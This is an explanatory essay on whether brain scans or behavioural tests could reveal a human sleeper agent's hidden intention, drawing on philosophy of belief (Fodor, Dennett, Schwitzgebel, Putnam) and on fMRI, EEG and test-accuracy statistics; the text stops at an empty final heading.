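# Reading beliefs and intentions from brain states: could scans reveal deception better than behavioural tests?

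## What a brain scan or a behavioural test would have to detect

People usually work out what others believe and intend from what they do and say. Over the past few decades, neuroscientists have added brain measurements to this evidence. Mecacci and Haselager (2017), in *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading*, use "brain reading" to mean the attempt to understand someone's mental states from brain measurements alone. Much of the practical interest concerns people with something to hide, and the hardest case is the sleeper agent, a spy who behaves loyally until his masters call on him. If his allegiance is a state of his brain, a good enough scanner might find it where years of observation had failed. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief or an intention is the kind of thing a scanner could find. Engineers now face a version of this question with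 artificial neural networks, whose internal states they can record in full.

### Two officers with the same record

Suppose two officers in the same intelligence service have held the same postings and earned the same appraisals. Neither has unexplained money or suspicious contacts, and both gave the same answers whenever the service vetted them. One is loyal, but the other has decided to copy files for a foreign service on the day a postcard of a certain harbour arrives, which has not happened and may never happen.

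Real sleeper agents seldom leave so little evidence, since someone has to recruit and instruct them, and that can leave traces. The example omits these traces so that the two men differ only in their state of mind. Anyone who wants to tell them apart must decide which of at least four things the test should detect: the act of lying, recognition of a secret, a current thought, or a belief or intention that persists whether or not the person is thinking about it.

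### Why the sleeper may be telling no lie

Lying is the most familiar target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, but the prisoner has still lied. A lie detector therefore has to detect a mismatch between what a person says and what he believes, which checking the facts will not always reveal.

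The definition also requires a statement, and for most of his career the sleeper makes none on the subject. He can deceive without one, as people do when they wear a police uniform they have no right to, pack a bag as though for a holiday, or keep silent. Some philosophers count it as deception to deliberately keep another person in a false belief, as the sleeper does in his daily work. A few writers extend the word "lying" to withholding information, but using the word that way doesn't change his mental state. An instrument that responds to the mental work of asserting a falsehood would have nothing to detect while he sits at his desk drafting an honest report.

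Questioning him may not reveal the arrangement, because he can truthfully deny ever having passed secrets to a foreign power. He has to confess, evade or lie only if he is asked about the arrangement itself, such as who has approached him or what he would do if they wrote. An evasive answer can also be true. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman who went out with her former boyfriend last night is asked whether she has seen him this week. She replies that he has been ill for a fortnight, which is true.

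The loyal officer may lie in his interview about an affair or his drinking. A flawless lie detector would then flag him and clear the sleeper, who told no lies in the interview.

### Recognition, passing thoughts and lasting states

A recognition test does not require anyone to lie. The examiner shows both officers a dozen postcards, including one of the harbour, and looks for a reaction that only someone with the hidden knowledge should have. The examiner must therefore already know the detail. The test also detects knowledge, which does not prove guilt, because a loyal officer who had read a counter-intelligence file about the harbour would recognise it too.

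To identify an intention, a scan would have to detect both what a thought is about and the person's attitude to it. Thoughts, beliefs and intentions are all about something, a feature that philosophers call intentionality and that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* glosses as "aboutness". What a mental state is about is its mental content. The content of the belief that the safe is empty is that the safe is empty. People can take different attitudes to the same content, so one man may fear what another intends. A scanner might show that an officer was thinking of handing files to a stranger, but he could be planning it, dreading it or remembering a thriller. A loyal officer on a counter-espionage desk has such thoughts all day, while a sleeper agent may go for weeks without one.

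A sleeper agent is still a sleeper agent in the weeks when he doesn't think about his mission, because people keep their beliefs and intentions even when they aren't thinking about them. Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be true, without implying religious faith or doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. His belief is "occurrent" on the rare occasions when the judgement crosses his mind. The rest of the time, even when he is asleep, he still has it as a standing belief.

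An intention can also exist without showing in behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses what the philosopher Donald Davidson called pure intending, where someone has decided to do something but has taken no step towards it, like a reviewer who has yet to open the book. An intention can also be conditional, as when someone intends to read tonight if there is nothing on the radio. The sleeper's intention seems both pure and conditional. It differs from temptation because it involves commitment, whereas the loyal officer might daydream about foreign money for years without deciding to do anything. Some philosophers, though, deny that any intending is pure. George Wilson held that a person who intends something for the future is already doing something with that aim, even if he is only biding his time. On that account, the sleeper has been acting on his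 intention since he formed it, although nobody watching could have seen the difference.

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way if certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) opens with the stock example of a glass that would shatter if struck. Philosophers call the striking the stimulus and the shattering the manifestation. Many say that a glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, even though a blow would not break it, because the packing only masks the disposition. A minority say that the wrapped glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. For the sleeper, the postcard is the stimulus and copying the files is the manifestation. If he were in hospital with a broken leg when the postcard came, he would copy nothing, but it would be strange to conclude that he had become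 loyal.

These distinctions affect where an examiner should look. Mecacci and Haselager separate occurrent states, which always involve brain activity at the time, from lasting traits, which might show up in either activity or anatomy. If a sleeper agent is thinking about lunch during a recording, the recording will capture that thought rather than his standing intention. To detect the intention, the examiner must either activate it with a question or a picture, or know what lasting feature of the brain to look for.

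### What the instruments record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood. When brain tissue becomes more active, it uses more oxygen, and within about two seconds the local blood supply rises by more than the tissue needs. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, give typical increases of 30 to 50% in blood flow but only 10 to 15% in oxygen consumption. The extra oxygenated blood changes the tissue's magnetic properties and raises the scanner's signal by about 0.6 to 0.8%, with a peak four to six seconds after the nerve cells become active. Because the effect is so small, slight head movements and changes in breathing can hide or imitate it.

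The fMRI signal is also a less certain guide to brain activity than textbooks suggest. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned 40 people who did mental arithmetic or recalled events from their own lives, and measured oxygen use separately from the ordinary fMRI signal. In about 40% of the voxels (the small cubes of tissue into which a scan divides the brain) where the signal changed significantly, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. This makes it harder to infer from a stronger signal that a region was working harder. It is less of a problem for a program that only has to tell two conditions apart, because the signal just has to differ reliably between them, whatever the cause.

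Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks events within milliseconds, whereas fMRI lags by seconds. According to the review *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI*, fMRI has the advantage of producing a three-dimensional map that locates activity in a way EEG cannot. An examiner therefore has reason to choose EEG to catch the first reaction to a word or a postcard, and fMRI to find where in the brain something happened.

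### How a decoder learns

Neither brain scans nor behavioural recordings come labelled with what the person was thinking or doing. *Can neuroscientists read your mind?* (Sahakian and Gottwald, 2019) describes how the neuroscientist Adrian Owen gave leading brain-imaging experts a scan of his own brain and asked what he had been doing. He had been telling a lie, but their answers included counting, doing sudoku, looking at disgusting pictures and doing nothing at all. This is one anecdote about one scan, but it shows why researchers rely on decoders, programs that learn from labelled recordings to predict the labels of new ones.

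Researchers first record a person's brain activity and label each recording with the mental state they know, or think they know, the person was in. A program then searches for patterns that go with each label. Next, the researchers test the program on new recordings and count how often it labels them correctly. This test is essential because a program can do very well on its training examples by learning patterns that occur in them only by chance. In a 2008 experiment that Sahakian and Gottwald describe, Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University scanned nine people as they thought about the properties of 60 nouns. For "castle", someone might imagine knights, cold and stone. The program learned from 58 of the words and then had to match the two remaining scans to the two remaining words. It matched them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

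A lie decoder would work in the same way, with "lie" and "truth" as its labels. A good score means more when the test recordings differ more from the training recordings. Classifying new answers from the same volunteers, in the same scanner and on the same task, is much easier than classifying a stranger's answers about a different kind of secret. In another study that Sahakian and Gottwald report, a program identified actors' emotions about 80% of the time when it was trained on the same actor's earlier scans, and about 70% of the time when it was trained on other people's. Training on the individual can also take hours in the scanner and requires their cooperation. The labels are another weak point. Mecacci and Haselager observe that, for many mental states, researchers can find out what a volunteer has in mind only by asking and assuming that the volunteer cooperates, which a sleeper is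 unlikely to do.

### How to tell whether a test is any good

Suppose 100 volunteers take a lie test, and 50 of them lie. If the test flags 40 of the 50 liars, its sensitivity is 80%. If it clears 45 of the 50 truthful people, its specificity is 90%. The five truthful people it flags are false positives, and the ten liars it misses are false negatives. Which error is worse depends on the use. Mecacci and Haselager suggest that a court might accept some false negatives but would hesitate over a method that could convict the innocent. An agency guarding its secrets may well prefer false positives to false negatives.

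Most tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as a lie. Lowering the cut-off catches more liars but also misclassifies more honest people as liars. Researchers therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truth. Suppose three lies score 9, 7 and 4, and two truths score 6 and 2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and a truth, so the AUC is five sixths, or 83%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect detector 100%.

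How far to trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among the people tested. Among the 100 volunteers, 40 of the 45 people flagged were liars. If a test with the same sensitivity and specificity were given to 5,000 officers, ten of them sleepers, it would flag eight sleepers and 499 of the 4,990 loyal officers, so only about one flagged officer in 63 would be a sleeper. Clearing all 5,000 without testing them would be right about 99.8% of the time, though it would miss every sleeper, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure for accuracy.

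### Behavioural tests and the polygraph

The alternative to a scan is a behavioural test in a broad sense, which includes a person's conduct over the years, what he says in interviews and his demeanour while he says it, and background checks on his money, travel and acquaintances. The polygraph fits here somewhat awkwardly, because it records bodily reactions such as heart rate and sweating while a person answers questions, and so measures neither the brain nor conduct in the ordinary sense. Mecacci and Haselager point out that such instruments typically detect only a general bodily change that tends to accompany strong emotion. The polygraph is grouped with the behavioural tests because, like an interview, it relies on a person's responses to questions. Many scanner experiments also rely on such responses, so the division is made for convenience.

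What any of these methods could reveal about the sleeper depends partly on what his allegiance consists in, and there are two main views. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes representationalism as the view that beliefs are "mental representations contained in the mind that play a causal role ...". On this view, the sleeper differs from his colleague in what he has stored in his head. Dispositionalism holds that he differs in how he is disposed to act, feel and reason, much as an extravert differs from an introvert, and that this difference need not come from any single thing in his head.

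## The view that beliefs are stored in the brain and could be found there

The best-known version of representationalism holds that people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese, and that the beliefs they store are sentences in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the idea was popular in the late Middle Ages, faded in the sixteenth century and revived in the 1970s, mainly because of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought* (1975). Fodor argued that the best psychological theories of his day already assumed an inner language, and that this was a good reason to believe in one. Defenders of the view mean literally that beliefs are stored as sentences. As Crane describes it in *The Language of Thought*, the view is that anyone with a belief has a sentence with that content "written" in their head.

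Fodor held that beliefs were real inner states that caused what people did, which is why his view appeals to anyone who hopes to find them with an instrument. He was arguing against behaviourists, who distrusted explanations that appealed to inner states. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he thought they had confused believing in mental states with believing in an immaterial mind. He also disagreed with philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, who found talk of beliefs useful in daily life but doubted that science could take it at face value. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, called Fodor's case against this consensus "vigorous" and "even frantic".

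### Fodor on what distinguishes one thought from another

Fodor set out the view in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*. He argued that to think that Marvin is melancholy is to represent Marvin as melancholy, and that nobody can do this without having a representation with that content. Mental states can then differ in two ways. Thinking that Marvin is melancholy differs from thinking that Sam is melancholy because the representations differ, and from hoping that Marvin is melancholy because the person stands in a different relation to the same representation.

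Fodor then added a stronger claim, that mental processes are computations. A computer responds to the form of its symbols and has no access to what they mean or whether they are true. His example was a program by Terry Winograd that answered questions about toy blocks and moved them around on request. The blocks did not exist, but the program ran as if they did because Winograd had arranged the computer's memory as it would have been with real blocks. Fodor concluded that if minds work like this, two thoughts of the same kind in one person, such as two beliefs, can differ in content only if their representations differ in form. An instrument might detect such a difference in form.

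This conclusion has two limits that matter for the officers. First, Fodor compared thoughts within a single person, so his argument leaves open whether two people's brains would encode the same thought in the same way. Second, if the loyal man works in counter-intelligence, the officers might share a representation of the plan and differ only in how they relate to it. Philosophers often picture such relations as boxes in the head, one for beliefs and another for desires. On this picture, an examiner who found the sentence would still need to know which box it was in.

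### The psychological evidence

The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum have defended a more recent version of the view against dispositionalism. They agree with Fodor that beliefs are relations to structured representations. They say a stored representation counts as a belief because it follows the laws cognitive scientists discover about how people acquire, store and change beliefs. They propose, for instance, that people acquire beliefs automatically, find evidence against them unpleasant, and hold them more firmly the more often they think of them.

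Some philosophers dislike the picture of beliefs stored in a box, because it suggests that all of a person's beliefs are in one place. They think people store beliefs in separate fragments that can contradict one another. The philosopher David Lewis, for example, once believed that Nassau Street ran east–west, that a nearby railway ran north–south, and that the two were parallel. He could believe all three because he never considered them together.

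Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that several psychological findings make sense if beliefs are representations but are hard to explain if beliefs are dispositions. One comes from a card-sorting task that the psychologist Jerome Bruner and his colleagues described in 1956. Some people had to make a pile of the spades and clubs, and others a pile of the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. These are the same cards, but the second group was much slower and made more mistakes. On a representational account, the second group's belief about the task contained two negations, and they had to translate each spade they saw into "not a diamond and not a heart". A dispositionalist can say that believing the second instruction is simply a disposition to sort slowly and badly, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask where that disposition comes from.

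Another finding is about how people change their minds. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had volunteers turn knobs, a task designed to be boring, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Afterwards, those paid $1 rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, whereas the people paid $1 felt an uncomfortable conflict between believing they were decent and believing they had lied for almost nothing, which they resolved by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this to show that beliefs causally affect one another in ways that common sense would not predict.

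The third finding, on inference, comes from Carlo Reverberi and his colleagues (2012), who showed people sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then flashed a number too briefly for them to notice it. People responded faster to an 8 after a hidden 3, but not to a 3 after a hidden 8. The effect ran only in the direction of inference that "if" allows, which suggests that the brain was working with the structure of the sentence. If seeing the sentence had merely linked the two numbers, the effect would be expected to run both ways.

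These results are good evidence that people have structured representations, but it is less clear that beliefs consist in them. A dispositionalist could agree that representations help explain people's dispositions and still say that believing is just having those dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that science should identify a thing with whatever best explains its behaviour. Card-sorting experiments cannot settle whether that principle is right, because it is about how to do metaphysics.

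All three experiments measured behaviour (speed, errors and ratings) rather than brain activity. The results give reason to think beliefs are stored in the brain, but they do not show what a stored belief would look like in brain tissue. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum dismiss attempts to match a belief to a brain area or a kind of neural state. They describe beliefs at the level of psychology, much as a programmer can describe what a program has stored without mentioning transistors.

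### From stored beliefs to a scanner

Dennett (1975), a critic of scanning, made one of the best cases for it in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*. He imagined Sam, a respected art critic who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know they are poor and be helping his son out of love, or love may have blinded him into thinking they are good. If he knows the truth, he will never admit it, so his whole life will look the same either way. Most people feel that Sam must believe one thing or the other. If they are right, a scientist might learn how Sam's brain stores the beliefs he openly holds, and use that knowledge to read the ones he hides.

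For the two officers, the argument runs like this:

1. The officers have behaved alike, and their records fit loyalty and treachery equally well.
2. Even so, one of them intends to copy the files and the other does not.
3. They differ in this way because of what each has stored in his head, and the role it plays there.
4. What the sleeper has stored will cause him to copy the files when the postcard comes.
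5. An instrument can detect the stored item before then, and someone can work out what it means.
6. So the instrument could tell the officers apart when a study of their conduct could not.

The first step describes the example. Steps 2 to 4 are philosophical, although psychology is relevant to them. Some philosophers would dispute step 2. Dennett reads Elizabeth Anscombe as holding that a person's beliefs and intentions are whatever makes the best sense of what he does and what happens to him over his life, so facts about his brain could not be relevant. This view is a weaker objection here than in Sam's case, because the sleeper's life will stop matching his colleague's if the postcard ever arrives. The view is harder to apply if the postcard never arrives.

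Step 3 is representationalism. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer a further argument for step 4. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Similarly, they say, a disposition to copy files would not make anyone copy them unless some mental event triggered it, and the obvious candidate is the activation of a stored representation.

Step 5 assumes a technology, and neither Fodor's argument nor the experiments support that assumption. It also requires both detecting a pattern in the brain and interpreting it. A machine might detect a pattern that nobody could interpret, or researchers might know roughly how the brain encodes intentions but have no instrument fine enough to detect one. Either failure would block the conclusion, even if representationalism were true.

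The conclusion also applies only to past conduct. If the service learned about the harbour, it could send both men the postcard and watch what they did. A scanner would be most valuable when nobody knows the trigger, but that is also when an examiner would have the least idea what to look for.

### Dennett's doubts about reading the brain

Dennett called the idea that brains store beliefs as sentences "brain writing". He found it tempting and said he had no proof that it was incoherent, but he raised difficulties that seemed to him impossible to overcome. He first asked what would have to be true for brain writing to exist and for a scientist, his "neurocryptographer", to read it. The writing would need a grammar, so that someone who had learned part of it could read new sentences. Its symbols would have to differ physically in ways an instrument could detect. The sentences would have to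 be broadly consistent and fit what the person plainly believes. The brain would also need a mechanism to read and act on them.

The last requirement is needed because a pattern in the sleeper's brain could be a reliable sign of something without influencing what he will do. Dennett cites a nerve signal in the locust that accurately encodes the position of its wings. When researchers blocked the signal and substituted random input, the locust flew just as well. The signal was apparently of no use to the locust, even though the researchers could decode it.

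A grammar is even more important for finding secrets. Dennett imagined a row of nine light bulbs whose 512 on-off patterns could stand for the numbers from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, someone who works out the rule from a few examples can read all the rest. If somebody assigned the patterns at random, the bulbs carry just as much information, but a person who has learned 500 patterns still has to guess which is which among the other 12. A brain might store information in this second way, and the examiner could then learn the patterns for everything the sleeper openly believes and be no closer to reading what he conceals.

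Dennett's best-known example is about writing to the brain instead of reading from it. Suppose the neurocryptographer rewires the brain of a man called Tom to insert the false belief "I have an older brother living in Cleveland". When a friend in a bar asks whether he has any brothers or sisters, Tom says he has an older brother in Cleveland. When the friend asks for the brother's name, Tom might be baffled by what he has just said and take it back. Or he might say he doesn't know the name, deny knowing anything else about this brother, and insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett thinks that in both cases the operation has given Tom a sentence to say, but not the belief that he has a brother.

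In a later talk, *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, Dennett made the scientist a neurosurgeon and added another outcome. The patient might start inventing details, such as that his brother is called Alfonso and drives a taxi. The patient might then really have the belief, but only because the operation had led him to form many related beliefs. Dennett concludes that beliefs come in systems, so a belief, unlike a written sentence, cannot exist by itself. This view is known as holism.

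An examiner who found a single incriminating sentence in someone's brain might not have found a belief, because people also remember sentences they don't believe. Dennett, for example, remembered a line from Chekhov's *Three Sisters* about Balzac having been married in Berditchev. He would have given that answer if offered a thousand dollars for it, but he did not count it among his beliefs. He also imagined a "Loyalty Commissar" who asks whether the man in the scanner is a true patriot, and a scientist who reports finding the words of the Pledge of Allegiance. That finding would not answer the Commissar's question, because a traitor would know the words too.

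Even reading someone's current thoughts would not settle every case. If Sam's dying thought was that he had fathered a great artist, he might still have been deceiving himself. Dennett then questions the intuition he started from and wonders whether there is any fact about which of the two things Sam believed.

### What a representationalist can say in reply

One reply is to deny that holding a belief requires holding other related beliefs. Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, explains how a mental-sentence theory would support this reply, although he argues against such theories. His example is Mrs T, who had been shocked by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901 and often talked about it. In old age she lost her memory, until she could no longer say what an assassination was, what dying was, or whether McKinley was alive. She still answered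 that he had been assassinated when asked what had happened to him.

Almost everyone Stich asked said that by then she no longer believed it. But suppose her illness had erased her other beliefs and left that one sentence intact. If which belief a sentence is depends on how it would interact with other beliefs if they were there, then she still had the same belief, because the sentence would work as before if the rest of her memory were restored. A representationalist can accept this result and say that ordinary intuition is wrong. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum already expect everyday judgements about who believes what to fail in many cases, and Stich himself warns that such judgements shift with how the question is worded. The reply is consistent, but it relies on a notion of belief that differs from the one people care about when they ask whether an officer is loyal.

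Unlike Tom and Mrs T, the sleeper allows a better reply. Nobody inserted his intention, and it is connected to his other beliefs. He knows what the harbour looks like and where the files are, remembers agreeing to the plan, expects to be paid, and has presumably thought about what happens if he is caught. If beliefs come in systems, an examiner can look for the whole system and check a reading of one part against the others. Dennett's example is a problem for a scanner that reports only one sentence.

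A loyal officer who has studied such plans may share many of the sleeper's beliefs, which would make it difficult for an examiner to find the sleeper's commitment among them.

Dennett also objected that people have too many beliefs to store. Anyone who knows what salt is also believes that it is not sugar, that tweed coats are not made of it, and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. A brain could store a core of beliefs and work out the rest when needed. But the part that worked them out would also need information, and if that information were stored as sentences, another part would be needed to use them, and so on without end. Dennett concluded that the brain must store at least some information in a form other than sentences.

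Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can accept that and still say that many beliefs are stored. They propose using response times to tell which ones. Retrieving a stored belief should usually take less time than inferring a new one, so people should be quicker to agree that there are eight planets than that there are fewer than 127. If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right, a scanner could find only what a person has stored. It might find nothing incriminating in an officer who has never considered treason but would agree to it at once if someone made the right offer.

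Fragmented storage also weakens the requirement that brain writing be consistent, since people may store contradictory beliefs in different places. This helps representationalism but makes the examiner's job harder. A sleeper agent who has spent twenty years posing as a loyal officer might store some genuinely loyal beliefs in one fragment and his arrangement with the foreign service in another, so finding the loyal beliefs would not clear him.

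### Does the scanner need sentences?

Egan's *Propositional Attitudes and the Language of Thought* separates two claims in Fodor's position. The first is that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to an inner item with that meaning. The second is that these items are built like sentences, from parts that can recur in other combinations. Dennett argues mostly against the second claim, and for some purposes the case for scanning does not need it.

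Suppose a service had scans of 200 officers, 100 of whom it later exposed as sleepers, and a decoder found a stable difference between the groups that also held for officers outside its training data. The service could then screen other officers without knowing how the brain represents harbours or files, or whether it uses anything like a language. It would need only a lasting physical difference that sleepers share and loyal officers lack. But a service is unlikely to have 100 known sleepers to learn from, and sleepers might not share such a difference. One may be waiting for a postcard and another for a telephone call, and their motives may range from money to conviction.

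Sentence-like storage would matter if the service wanted to discover a plan it had never come across. If the brain built its representations from reusable parts, an examiner who had learned the parts for "copy", "files" and "postcard" from harmless thoughts could recognise a new combination of them. That would be impossible with a code like the random light bulbs. Even with reusable parts, the examiner would have to know what each part meant. This raises what Fodor called the disjunction problem, which is to explain why a symbol triggered by both postcards and similar-looking photographs should mean "postcard" rather than "postcard or photograph".

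The argument for scanning therefore needs nearly all of Fodor's theory if scans have to read people's secrets, but less of it if they only have to sort people into known types. People who reject representationalism can also accept this weaker version. Eric Schwitzgebel, a leading dispositionalist, objects to the idea of stored beliefs partly because people often half-believe things. But a dispositionalist can agree that something in the sleeper's brain makes him disposed to copy the files, just as something in the structure of glass makes it fragile.

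## The view that beliefs and intentions are dispositions

Modern dispositionalism goes back to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle gave the example of believing that ice is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this says so without hesitation, to himself as well as to others, and objects when anyone denies it. He also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other skaters. For Ryle, believing that the ice is thin is being prone to do and feel such things. He was attacking the idea of the mind as a "ghost in the machine", a hidden inner agent that works the body.

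The shudders and imagined disasters suggest that Ryle was not a behaviourist, someone who thinks that talk about the mind is really talk about outward behaviour, though many philosophers remember him as one. He also wrote about silent conversations that nobody else could overhear. Owens (2014), in *A defence of dispositionalism*, argues that Ryle was no behaviourist. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, more cautiously claims Ryle as the first advocate of his own view, but a wavering one, because Ryle sometimes seemed to suggest that a theory of mind could do without inner experience.

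### Dispositions to act, feel and reason

Schwitzgebel's standard example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. A woman who believes this tends to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, and to offer one to a thirsty guest. She would feel surprised if she opened the door and found none, and she is ready to conclude that there is beer in the house. Schwitzgebel calls tendencies to act behavioural dispositions, tendencies to have conscious experiences phenomenal dispositions, and tendencies to move from one mental state to another, as in drawing a conclusion, cognitive dispositions. On his view, having the belief means having enough of the tendencies that people ordinarily associate with it. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient. Even someone who inwardly agrees with a sentence may not believe it, because she may have misunderstood it or be deceiving herself.

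*A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) extends the account to other attitudes, including intentions. On this view, the sleeper's intention involves much more than a tendency to copy files when the postcard comes. He would look for an excuse to refuse a transfer that would end his access to the files. He would feel a jolt if he saw the harbour on a colleague's calendar, and he takes the plan for granted when he thinks about his retirement. His record may show none of this, because nobody has offered him the transfer or hung up the calendar.

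This wider pattern distinguishes the sleeper from an officer who has never thought of treason but would agree to it for enough money. The officer is also disposed, in one sense, to betray his service, but he makes no plans that depend on doing so, and an accusation would astonish him. A dispositionalist can therefore call him corruptible without saying that he intends to betray it.

People can also be wrong about their own attitudes. In Schwitzgebel's *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), a man sincerely says that women are as intelligent as men, yet is surprised when a woman makes a clever remark in a meeting. Schwitzgebel concludes that questionnaires reveal what people say, which may differ from how they generally act. Vetting interviews have the same weakness. An officer who tells his service that he would never betray it may be sincere but mistaken, in which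 case he would pass even a perfect lie detector test.

### Putnam's super-Spartans

The sleeper behaves just like a loyal officer, so a theory that ties belief to behaviour might seem to imply that he is loyal. The best-known version of this worry, from Putnam's *Brains and Behavior* (1965), concerns pain. Putnam was attacking logical behaviourism, which originally held that all talk about mental events translates into talk about actual or potential outward behaviour. He imagined a community of "super-spartans" who feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat. They admit to agony, but only in a pleasant voice. He then imagined people who had been super-spartans for so long that they stopped talking about pain and pretended not to know the word. One of them could be in pain without showing it in anything he says or does. He might think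 that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and then that screaming would disgrace his family.

Putnam compared pain to a disease. When doctors discovered the virus that causes polio, they concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease. He thought that pain is similarly the normal cause of groaning, rather than the groaning itself.

Putnam also thought that scientists could expose the pretenders by examining their brains. Finding the electrical "spikes" that accompany pain in ordinary people would not be enough, since the pretenders might be built differently. Suppose, though, that scientists found brain waves that a simple code turned into coherent English, and that in ordinary people the English matched what they were thinking. If the same code turned the pretenders' waves into complaints about pain, chance could not plausibly explain it. Putnam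 allowed that further evidence could overturn even this conclusion. Scientists might find another kind of wave that decoded into the pretenders' gloating about having fooled them with the first kind.

One reply is that Putnam held the behaviourists to too strict a standard. According to *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, most behaviourists claimed only that a person's state of mind affects his dispositions to behave in some way that others could discover. The sleeper easily meets that condition, because he would copy the files. Even the pretenders might meet it, since one who gave up their code of honour would presumably start to groan.

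Schwitzgebel has an easier reply, because his account counts tendencies to feel and think as dispositions. The super-Spartans have the inner tendencies that go with their state of mind, and their wish to hide it explains why they don't show the outward ones. He uses the example to defend his account of belief and does not hold a dispositional theory of pain. People who fake a belief can be explained in the same way. An extravert who accepts a large sum to act like an introvert is still an extravert, and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Fundamental Argument for Dispositionalism about Belief*, points out that pretenders still rely on what they really believe when they plan the deception. When the sleeper praises the service at a farewell dinner, for example, he chooses his words to protect his arrangement.

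This reply depends on the phrase "all else being equal". Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge and deny it because he is stingy, or because a gunman has told him to. To decide whether such a denial is excusable, Schwitzgebel considers how much of Joe's other behaviour would also fail to fit the belief. If the gunman left, Joe would go back to acting like a man with beer in his fridge. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can turn this into an exact rule. In a comment on his blog post *Two-Layer Metaphysics* (2024), he admits some sympathy with the criticism that such qualifications are "too hand-wavy". The vagueness is dangerous in counter-intelligence, where a determined accuser can dismiss any loyal act as a pretence. To be fair to the officer, the accuser needs some evidence of disloyalty besides the conduct he dismisses.

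### Three problems for stored beliefs

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, also attacks representationalism directly, partly through what he calls the problem of causal specification. Suppose Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. A representationalist who takes storage literally should be able to say which stored representation caused her to get up: that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the fridge door, or that there are at least three bottles of Lucky Lager in there. If nine such details can each vary in ten ways, there are a billion candidates. Schwitzgebel imagines a friend saying that Cynthia believed there was beer in the fridge, and someone with a "brain-o-scope" correcting the friend because the active representation was really about Lucky Lager in the door. He thinks the correction would be absurd. A representationalist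 might reply that one complex, map-like representation covers all these details. But Cynthia cannot attend to the whole map at once, so the representationalist must still say which parts of it she used.

The problem of tacit belief concerns which beliefs people have stored. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine and more than four. Schwitzgebel argues that such descriptions of what a person thinks range gradually from apt to silly, and he objects to drawing a sharp line between stored beliefs and those the person could merely infer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose using response times to find the line, but response times might also change gradually.

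Gradual forgetting raises a further problem for the view that beliefs are stored representations. At college, Schwitzgebel could easily recall that his roommate's best friend had the surname Guericke. Later he could only pick the name out from similar ones, then he did so less and less reliably, and eventually he forgot it altogether. There was no precise moment at which he stopped believing that this was the man's name, but there should have been one if a representation is either stored or not. A representationalist can answer that the representation survived for years while access to it got worse. That may be a good theory of memory, but it is odd to say that a man who can't recall a name, and sincerely denies knowing it, still believes that it is Guericke.

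These problems count against a scanner meant to list a person's exact beliefs. A service that only wants to know whether an officer intends to betray it could ignore most of them, but it would still have to deal with beliefs that come in degrees. A sleeper agent who has spent twenty years among colleagues he likes may have become partly loyal. Schwitzgebel describes a mother, Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana but becomes suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he does smoke it. Schwitzgebel holds that someone who knew all her dispositions would know everything about what she believed, yet could not answer yes or no when asked whether she believes her son smokes. If some sleepers are like Geraldine, a scanner that could report only "loyal" or "disloyal" would misdescribe them either way.

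### Would a scan change the verdict?

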